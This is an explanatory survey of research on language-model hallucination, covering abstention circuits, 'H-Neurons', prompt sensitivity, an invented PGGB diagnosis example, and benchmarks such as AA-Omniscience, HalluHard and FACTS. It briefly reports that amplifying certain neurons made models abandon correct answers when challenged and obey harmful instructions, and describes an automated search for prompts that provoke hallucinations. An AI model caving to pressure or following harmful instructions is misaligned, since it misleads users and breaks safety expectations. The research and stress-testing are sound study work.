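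### Using the circuit to decide when to abstain

The margin is the sum of all the contributions, so it can hide useful patterns among them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from the circuit's separate contributions how likely a question was to be answerable, and to abstain if the estimate was too low. On questions it wasn't trained on, the network decided correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% when the sign of the margin was used to decide. A network that used the same number of randomly chosen components from outside the circuit was correct about 69% of the time.

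Most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Half the questions were answerable, so the published figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the model would answer fell only from about 30% to 24%. Accuracy rose from 71% to 92% on KUQ, but only from 67% to 75% on SQuAD. On two datasets not used to train the network, its accuracy was 6.9 percentage points higher than the margin's.

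Nguyen and colleagues study only one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers an unanswerable question. They exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday for Adam Kalai or an invented meaning for PGGB. It is unclear whether the same components produce both kinds of error.

### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did study wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. For every neuron in the feed-forward layers, they measured how large its output was compared with the whole layer's output:

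$$\frac{\lVert h^{(j)}_t \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's output at token $t$, and $h^{(j)}_t$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. They averaged this separately over the tokens that contained the answer and over the other tokens.

A classifier then learned to recognise false answers from these numbers. Training penalised the size of each neuron's weight, which pushed most of the weights to zero. The neurons that kept positive weights are called H-Neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons. They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons in the six models tested.

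On new trivia questions, the classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate at identifying false answers, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap", accuracy ranged from 97% for Llama 3.3 70B to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

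Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-Neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading passage, abandon a correct answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The increases were not always steady. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is untrue. None of the four tests used ordinary factual questions like those used to identify the neurons, so the results are better evidence that the neurons are linked to compliance than that they cause wrong answers to trivia questions.

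The H-Neurons seem to arise in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the assistants detected hallucinations better than chance in the pretrained versions of the same models, and post-training changed the H-Neurons' weights relatively little. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining already produces false answers, but it doesn't establish that these neurons produce them.

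### Are H-Neurons a distinct set?

If H-Neurons carry a general hallucination signal, a classifier trained on one subject should work on others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* with five models and six subjects, including law, finance, science and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when they trained and tested a classifier on the same subject, but only 0.563 when they tested it on a different one.

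The tasks differed in more than their subject, however. The finance task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, the moral task was to judge behaviour, and the code task was to find security flaws. Any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. The classifiers may have failed to transfer partly because choosing the wrong label is a different kind of error from inventing a fact.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested only factual questions, and their classifiers did transfer between datasets. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on any one of three datasets performed better than chance on the other two, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. But the neurons differed between datasets. The trivia and biomedical sets had four in common, and no neuron appeared in all three.

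The selection method can explain how both results are possible. Suppose ten thermometers hang in the same room and we want to use as few as possible to predict whether the heating is on. One is enough, and slightly different readings could lead us to pick another. Similarly, 19 of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected correlated strongly with at least one neuron the method had left out. When they switched to a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection still ranked near the top.

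Cavus and colleagues also switched the selected neurons off. Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the selected neurons mainly caused false answers, we might expect accuracy to rise. The scoring counted abstentions as wrong, so some of the drop could come from the model abstaining more, but the published accuracy doesn't separate abstentions from false answers. The researchers also didn't check whether switching the neurons off damaged the model's other abilities.

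H-Neurons are therefore better understood as a small sample from a larger group of related neurons than as where hallucinations start. We can also learn little from them about the choice to abstain, because Gao and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones and recorded the neurons while the model was already answering.

### Explaining the response to one prompt

The Karpathy question is the best-explained single prompt here, because when Lindsey and colleagues changed the features they thought were responsible, the model abstained instead of giving the invented title. The other studies mostly describe averages, which can mislead about a particular response. On the question about the Scottish Parliament, the circuit's main contributions added up to −5.22, which clearly favours abstaining, but the full margin was +1.37, which favours answering. The difference came from parts of the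 model that Nguyen and colleagues had not included in the circuit.

The contributions to a margin don't show what would happen if an engineer changed one component. Layer 19 added 8.27 to the margin on the multiple sclerosis question, but removing it would also change what the later layers receive, and so what they add. An engineer would have to remove the layer and run the prompt again to see the effect. A stealth edit doesn't require this test, because it can force "I don't know" regardless of what made the model answer.

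PGGB may be another half-familiar name. The letters might resemble known abbreviations enough to suppress an abstention, without leading to the right expansion. The experiments on familiarity didn't test this, because they used the names of people, places and works, not initials. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a researcher could look for familiarity features that are active on "PGGB", weaken them and see whether the model's answer changes from "Perfect Guard Group Buy" to "I don't know". If it didn't, the cause would have to be elsewhere, perhaps in the wording of the question, which implies that the letters stand for something.

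## Why does one prompt fail when a similar one succeeds?

A model might give an invented name when a user asks what PGGB stands for, but reply "not that I know of" when asked whether PGGB is an established abbreviation. The wording is an obvious possible explanation, since "not that I know of" is a natural reply to the second question. The difference could also be due to chance, because another attempt at the first question might have produced a reply that the name is unknown. If two prompts each have a failure rate of 0.5 and each is tried once, there is a 50% chance that one will fail and the other succeed.

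### How much is chance?

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model passes one prompt and fails a similar one by chance. Their test has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

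If a model answers a prompt correctly $c$ times out of six, the probability that four of those answers, picked at random, are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A single wrong answer in six reduces this from 1 to 1/3. A family's score is the product of the results for its four prompts, so one unreliable prompt can lower it sharply.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of its individual responses right and an average family score of 92.4%. If its errors had fallen at random across responses, its family score would have been only about 70%, because the score requires 16 right answers in a row. Its errors were therefore concentrated in a few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

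More reasoning mainly reduces failures that occur on some attempts at a prompt but not others. When GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned very little, it had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four attempts at a prompt right and a 90.7% chance of getting all four right. With more reasoning, the first figure stayed at 97.9% and the second rose to 97.5%. Almost all the variation between attempts disappeared, but the prompts that had failed on every attempt still failed.

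Most of these failures don't look like missing skills. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failing prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt. They failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three prompts combined. All four prompts follow the same logic, so some detail of that one presumably caused the failures.

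The test exaggerates how often easy prompts fail, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of the models they used during writing had answered incorrectly. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so the balance between chance and consistent failure may differ for factual questions.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to everyday use. The charity put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the answers to 22 of the questions. Many of the answers were reliable. In a handful of cases, a model clearly failed to give consistent answers, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. An answer can change from one day to the next by chance, but also because a company has updated its chatbot overnight or the facts themselves have changed.

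### Questions that assume something exists

Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether wording matters in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking models different questions about the same nonexistent things. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "pericline circuit" and "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They counted every response as a hallucination unless the model abstained.

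Six open models hallucinated in 33.4% of their responses when asked what one of these things means, but in 16.2% when asked whether it exists. The next table gives results from a smaller test that included more models. Its rates are for invented terms, excluding names of events, places and works.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
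| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

The hidden assumption can't be the whole explanation. A question about when something originated also assumes that it exists, yet Llama hardly ever answered one, and it did worse when asked directly whether something existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places have a narrower range of plausible answers than questions about meaning. The invented terms may also invite definitions. "Levamisole dermatitis", which is on their list, combines a real drug with a real condition. A model that explained it as skin inflammation caused by levamisole would be making a sensible guess, but the response would probably count as a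 hallucination unless the model made clear that it was guessing.

An assumption in the question probably also matters for obscure abbreviations that are real, such as PGGB, because models treated invented things much as they treated rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention rates for invented and rare real things had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common real things.

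A response can also begin with appropriate doubt and still make false claims. When asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, Mistral 7B called it "not a widely known aviation incident", then described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented claims in 11 of them.

### Missing context and requests for extra detail

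When a prompt comes with a source text, a small change can remove something the model needs or ask for something the text doesn't contain. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find such changes. They had Mistral 7B answer 500 prompts. A second model scored the severity of hallucination in each response from 0 to 100 and explained the score. Another copy of Mistral then used this feedback to rewrite the prompt, for up to five rounds. For each prompt, the researchers kept the rewrite that drew the worst response.

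They ran the search once to provoke unsupported additions, which raised the average score from 25.11 to 82.15, and once to provoke errors in reasoning or interpretation, which raised it from 29.06 to 78.85. Keeping the worst of several responses would raise the score somewhat even if the rewriting did nothing, because responses vary by chance. The first rewrite alone raised the score by an average of 24.65 points, which is better evidence that the changes to the prompt mattered.

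Most often, the rewriting model cut source material or removed instructions that told the model to avoid unsupported claims and to abstain when evidence was lacking. In other cases, the rewritten prompt asked for more than the source contained. One original prompt asked about Mississippi's role in a historical text, and the rewritten version asked the model to elaborate on the state's secession and its position in the Confederacy. A model could answer the rewritten version correctly from general knowledge and still go beyond the text.

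Some of these rewrites are unfair tests because the source no longer includes the answer. An expert checked 50 rewrites and found that 35 could be answered from the source and didn't ask for outside information. In a stricter check, with help from a model, Lee and colleagues identified 219 valid prompts. Of these, 89 (41%) still drew unsupported claims, compared with 58% of the full set of 1,000 rewrites. Invalid prompts therefore explain some of the failures, but far from all. We would need the same count for the original prompts to tell how many of the 89 failures the rewriting caused.

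Users can leave out context without noticing. Full Fact found that several models answered questions about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as if one answer applied everywhere. Adding "in Scotland" to the same question might have produced a correct answer, but a model should still mention that the rules vary when the user doesn't specify a nation.

Rewording a prompt in a way that makes one model hallucinate may have little effect on another. Lee and colleagues gave 200 of the rewritten prompts to five models, including the one the search had targeted. Each model hallucinated severely on 107 to 114 of them, but only 20 prompts caused severe hallucinations in all five. If the models had failed independently, we would expect about 11. Some of the disagreement between models may be due to chance.

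### Familiar answers that override the prompt

A model can follow a familiar pattern and answer wrongly even when the prompt contains all the information it needs. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which usually makes sense for such a short distance, but the car has to be there to be washed.

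Their explanation is that the prompt contains two cues. The short distance suggests walking, and the car wash requires driving. If $P_s$ is the probability of the tempting answer and $P_r$ is that of the right one, their theorem says roughly that

$$\frac{P_s}{P_r} \geq \frac{f_s}{f_r} \cdot \frac{a_s}{a_r}$$

Each cue suggests a task, such as choosing transport by distance. Here $f$ is how common each cue-task pair is in the pretraining text, and $a$ is how strongly the pair leads to its answer. If text linking short distances with walking is four times as common as text linking car washes with bringing a car, and both lead equally strongly to their answers, then walking is at least about four times as probable as driving.

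The theorem assumes that nothing else in the prompt shifts the balance between the two cues, so it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues accept that this assumption fails if training has taught a model how the two cues relate. A model trained on discussions of the car wash riddle could therefore answer it correctly and still fail on a new riddle of the same kind.

A test of everyday choices like this one used 500 questions in which the tempting option breaks some practical constraint. Without search or other tools, the Gemini model got 18 wrong, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

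A second test used pairs of similar scientists. Each of its 2,925 questions gives a biography that broadly fits both people, then a fact that rules one out. A simplified example describes a physicist and university teacher who did not formulate special relativity, and the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may answer "Einstein" because he is so closely associated with relativity, even though the word "not" excludes him. When the two names were the only options, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting.

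Hu and colleagues also asked the model about the deciding facts separately. Many errors remained even when it answered those questions correctly. A missing fact can't explain these errors unless the correct answers were lucky guesses, so the scientist test is stronger evidence than a riddle alone. But even if the model knew the fact, that doesn't prove that word frequencies in the training text caused the model to ignore it.

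Such errors also occur in *Humanity's First Exam*. In about 8% of the wrong responses, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the detail that had changed.

### Does the direction of a question matter?

In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues described the "reversal curse," in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that "B is A." GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked for Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. It named celebrities' parents correctly 79% of the time, but when given a parent, it named the celebrity correctly only 33% of the time.

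Those questions also differ in how familiar the people are, because web pages mention Tom Cruise far more often than his mother. Berglund and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people. After GPT-3 learned statements that put the description before the name, it supplied the name from the description about 97% of the time but almost never supplied the description from the name.

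Next-token training helps explain this. A sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name trains the model to predict her name from his, but doesn't directly train it to predict his name from hers. Models can usually reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the problem is what training stores in the weights, not an inability to reverse the statement.

Developers can reduce the effect by also training models on text with the order of the words or names reversed. Golovneva and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained this way did much better on reversed questions. The Tom Cruise example is no longer a good test, because articles about the reversal curse now give the fact in both directions. The old figures are also of little use for judging current models. It is still worth testing both directions for an obscure fact that the training text states in only one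 order, especially when the model can't search.

### A model's own mistakes and other people's

A prompt that would otherwise succeed can also fail because of earlier text in the conversation. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked models yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually answered before explaining. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 9677 = 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no.

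In separate conversations, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false explanations as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the models could often identify a false claim when they weren't continuing from their own wrong answer. However, every claim they checked was false, so any bias towards answering "no" would have raised these figures. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

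Zhong, Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that a false description earlier in the conversation also makes models that describe pictures less accurate. The accuracy of open models on related questions fell by at least 31%.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they are less likely to commit to a guess in the first word. But correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. Kelly and colleagues identified 132 failures in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, most of them by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

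A document in the prompt can mislead a model in much the same way. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and supplied passages with altered answers. The models replaced their own correct answers with the passage's wrong ones more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had assigned their original answer a low probability.

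Models also make the opposite error. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in supplied passages and found that models sometimes still gave the original name, which they had learned in training. The right answer depends on whether the user wants the answer given in the passage or the true one, so two prompts with the same passage can require different answers.

### Diagnosing the PGGB prompt

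To find out why a model fails on "What does PGGB stand for?", an engineer can change one thing at a time and compare failure rates. In the following example, the model answers each prompt 50 times without web search, each time in a new conversation so that earlier mistakes can't influence it. The counts are invented.

| Test | Result | Most likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
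| Repeat the original question | 46 false answers, mostly different, and 4 right ones | The model has met the right name but seldom retrieves it | It assembled the right name from common words by luck |
| Ask "Is PGGB an established abbreviation?" | 38 responses say that the model doesn't know of it | The original question encourages guessing by assuming an answer | The model responds this way about most abbreviations |
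| Ask for "the full form of PGGB" | 44 false answers | The exact words matter little | Both wordings make the same assumption |
| Add "in British film and television" | 15 false answers | The original question lacked context | The hint makes the name easier to guess |
| Ask "What is the Production Guild of Great Britain?" | 47 accurate descriptions | The model knows of the guild but seldom gets from the initials to the name | The full name reveals much of the answer |
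| State the meaning of PGGB in the prompt, then ask | 50 right answers | The model can use the fact when it has it | Nearly every cause predicts this |

The prompt in the first row failed in 46 of 50 attempts, so its failure rate is almost certainly above 0.8 and a single failure is not just bad luck. If the model had given "Perfect Guard Group Buy" all 50 times, a false association or a mistake in the training text would be a more likely cause than a fresh guess each time. The drop from 46 false answers to 15 when the prompt mentions film and television is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 46 and 44 could easily be.

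The engineer should compare the model's answer to the existence question about PGGB with its answers about a famous abbreviation, such as BBC, and several made-up ones. If the model says it doesn't know any of them, its answer about PGGB is uninformative. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

Reversing a question about an abbreviation takes some care. Asking "What are the initials of the Production Guild of Great Britain?" would be useless, because the model can copy the letters from the name. Asking the model to describe the guild tests whether it has learned anything about it, but not whether training linked the guild to those four letters.

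Supplying the correct fact in the prompt is most informative when the model still gets the answer wrong, because we would normally expect it to succeed. If the model still answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" when the prompt gave the right meaning, the engineer should suspect an association strong enough to override the prompt. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes models that judged claims with and without relevant summaries of fact-checking articles. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best set-up scored 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without them. The researchers concluded that access to the right information is the main limit. But the summaries came from articles that assess such claims, so they may have supplied the verdict along with the evidence.

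In this invented case, the model evidently knows something about the guild. The assumption in the question and the lack of context both seem to contribute to the failure. The model may have learned several meanings for PGGB and picked the wrong one, or it may only weakly associate the letters with the guild. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations, but mentioning film and television would help in either case. The engineer could ask the model for every meaning of PGGB it knows, but that could also lead it to make some up.

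If every version of the prompt had failed except the one that stated the answer, the engineer couldn't tell from the tests whether the fact was never in the training data or was there but the model can't retrieve it. The engineer would have to search the training data, if the developer makes it available. Finding the guild's initials there would rule out the first explanation, but the engineer would still need to examine the model's internals to learn why it doesn't retrieve them.

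## How are hallucinations measured?

A hallucination rate is a percentage, and tests differ in what it is a percentage of. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and had a hallucination rate of 86%. No model had answered more correctly. The two figures add up to more than 100% because Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates them from different sets of questions.

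Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

where $i$ is the number of wrong answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. Right answers don't appear in the formula. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

If the test had 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would have answered 57 correctly and about 37 incorrectly (86% of the remaining 43). The other 6 would be abstentions or partly correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a results page from the same month, supports this count. It gives GPT-5.5 a score of 20, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

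| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions not answered correctly | 37 of 43 | 86% |
| Questions attempted, if the other 6 were all abstentions | 37 of 94 | 39% |
| All questions | 37 of 100 | 37% |

The 86% is useful for judging how readily a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer, and the 39% for judging how many of its answers to distrust. The two are easy to confuse. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* divided 86 by 57 and reported 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The real ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

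The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right and 20 wrong and abstaining on 20. Its rate is 20 out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. A newer version correctly answers ten of the questions the old one abstained on, and its other responses are the same. It still gets 20 wrong, but its rate is now 20 out of 30, or 67%.

### The latest AA-Omniscience results

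Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

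Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the new version, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between the two figures implies that it answers about 12 questions in 100 wrong. Its hallucination rate must therefore be near 57%, or 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis rounds to 4%.

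The more precise figure of 4.2% comes from a news report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Voss writes that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which again treats the rate as a share of all questions rather than of those the model didn't answer correctly. Voss also lists Carbon among the models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That leaves at most 55 questions in 100, and 4.2% of 55 is 2.3, so Carbon gave a wrong answer to no more than about 2 questions in 100.

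Carbon makes fewer errors than Fable but also gives fewer right answers. The top three net scores all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, and the lowest of them is 64, so Carbon can't have answered much more than 66% of questions correctly. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, Fable scores higher. Carbon starts to score higher when the penalty reaches between about 1.2 and 3.5 times the credit for a right answer, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy.

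A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

### What AA-Omniscience tests

Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from reference works, official documentation and other authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and each question has one short answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The expected answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. The models have no search or other tools, and their instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

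That instruction makes the test a fair measure of whether a model can abstain when asked to, but a weaker guide to ordinary chats, where users seldom include one. Each model also answers every question only once, which is enough to estimate an average over thousands of questions but not the failure rate of any one prompt. The test does not cover long answers, where a model can get the main point right and invent the details.

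The net score also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in the original results.

### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers in conversations. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model being tested answers, another model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

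For the first three subjects, a judging program checks the answers in these steps:

1. Pick out individual claims, each with its citation, and sample five from every response.
2. Search the web for the cited source and fetch its full text, including PDFs.
3. Select the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. Decide whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

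The full text matters because a model can cite a real paper and make up what is in it. One claim in the study was that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper is real, but the answers to its questions must not change over time.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and fails the whole response if it finds even one. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the other subjects and all 200 from programming.

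| Model | Legal, share of claims | Research, share of claims | Medical, share of claims | Programming, share of responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

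The last column averages percentages of claims with percentages of responses, so it is useful for ranking models but is not a percentage of either. A true claim about research fails if the model cites the wrong paper for it, so the 84.0% for Opus does not mean that 84% of what it wrote about research was false. Without a search engine, a model has to recall both the fact and its source.

Search fixes most bad references, but many claims still aren't supported by the sources they cite. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, the share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results.

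The follow-up questions measure how the hallucination rate changes over a conversation, which single questions can't. In the three subjects with citations, the rate rose, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the questions became narrower.

### HalluLens and FACTS

HalluLens, from Bang and colleagues, comes closer to testing what a model learned from its training data. One part asks short questions about Wikipedia articles, another asks for longer answers based on them, and a third asks about things that don't exist. GPT-4o declined about 4% of the short questions and got 45% of the rest wrong, while Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. That means GPT-4o gave wrong answers to about 43% of all the short questions, and Llama to about 12%. Llama had a much lower error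 rate by either measure, but it got only 32% of all the short questions right, against 53% for GPT-4o.

Fan and colleagues object that a model can contradict Wikipedia and still agree with something else in its training data. Their results also suggest that questions about invented things are a poor substitute for questions about obscure real ones. They asked models about made-up artworks and papers and about little-known real ones, using the same templates for both. The models abstained more on the invented items and gave more false answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real but obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess. PGGB would be one of these obscure real items. In Jung and Gonen's tests on invented terms, models treated invented and obscure real items much more alike, so the difference may depend on how believable the inventions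 are.

FACTS, a set of four tests from Google, includes one on faithfulness to a document. In the original version, Google DeepMind (2024) gave models 1,719 prompts, each with instructions, a document and a request. Judge models first check whether the response addresses the request, then whether the document supports it. Without the first check, a model could score well by copying one safe sentence from the document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes the test as measuring long responses against the supplied document, so it doesn't assess whether the document itself is correct.

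*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated this test and added three others, which cover short questions answered from memory, questions that need a search tool, and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall with 68.8%, but it scored 69.0% on faithfulness to a document, behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.2%. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported that GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.17%.

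Subtracting such a score from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because a response can also fail by being unhelpful. In the image test, a response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. One response described all the essentials of a mural correctly but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature.

### Errors by judges and answer keys

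All these tests use language models as judges. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two people who spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten responses about research papers. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was correct, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of these decisions about support. An older method, which uses search-result snippets instead of full texts, reached 81.8% agreement.

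How much a judge's errors matter depends on the rate it is measuring. If the true rate is $h$, the judge misses a share $m$ of the hallucinations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the sound claims, the measured rate is

$$h(1-m) + (1-h)f$$

Suppose $m$ and $f$ are both 0.12. A true rate of 30% then comes out as 35%, which is tolerable, but a true rate of 5% comes out as 16%. As models improve, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the measured rate.

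A judge's misses and false alarms may not cancel out. In Cheng and colleagues' image test, the judge found 78% of the responses that human annotators had marked as containing a contradiction. But when it reported a contradiction, the annotators agreed only 63% of the time, so the judge probably makes models look worse than they are.

Judges may also favour models related to them. Fan and colleagues test GPT-5-mini and also use it as the judge. The original FACTS document test averaged the verdicts of three models from different companies, which should reduce this bias but not errors that all three make.

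Short answers are easier to grade, but someone still has to decide which ones count as hallucinations. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include an example question about which version of the software package NumPy introduced a feature. The expected answer is 1.5.0, and the instructions class "1.5" as wrong. In another example, a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but names two possible people, one of them correct, and the instructions class this as an abstention. Both decisions are defensible, but the first counts an incomplete answer as a hallucination.

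Answer keys contain mistakes too. The SimpleQA paper estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions have errors, and GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1% on it, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Similar mistakes distort AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate most for the best models. If a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 9, its hallucination rate is 57%. If 3 of the 12 answers marked wrong were actually correct, fixing the key would lower the rate to 50%.

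Leaked questions cause errors in the other direction, since a model trained on the answers will seem to know more than it does. Cheng and colleagues keep about half of their questions private, and HalluLens generates new ones. HalluHard has no answer key to leak, because the judge looks up whatever the model cites. Artificial Analysis publishes only a sample of its questions. When version 1.1 came out, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. It was too early for training on the new public questions to affect the scores, but they provide a baseline. If models later do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage would be the likely explanation.

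### Why rankings differ

Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first on AA-Omniscience when the test appeared, but eleventh of 15 on FACTS. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second on FACTS, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.

Much of the difference comes from abstention, because FACTS reports accuracy while AA-Omniscience's main score penalises errors. Opus 4.1 was 36% accurate on AA-Omniscience, slightly below the best models' 39%, but it came first on the main score because it guessed less.

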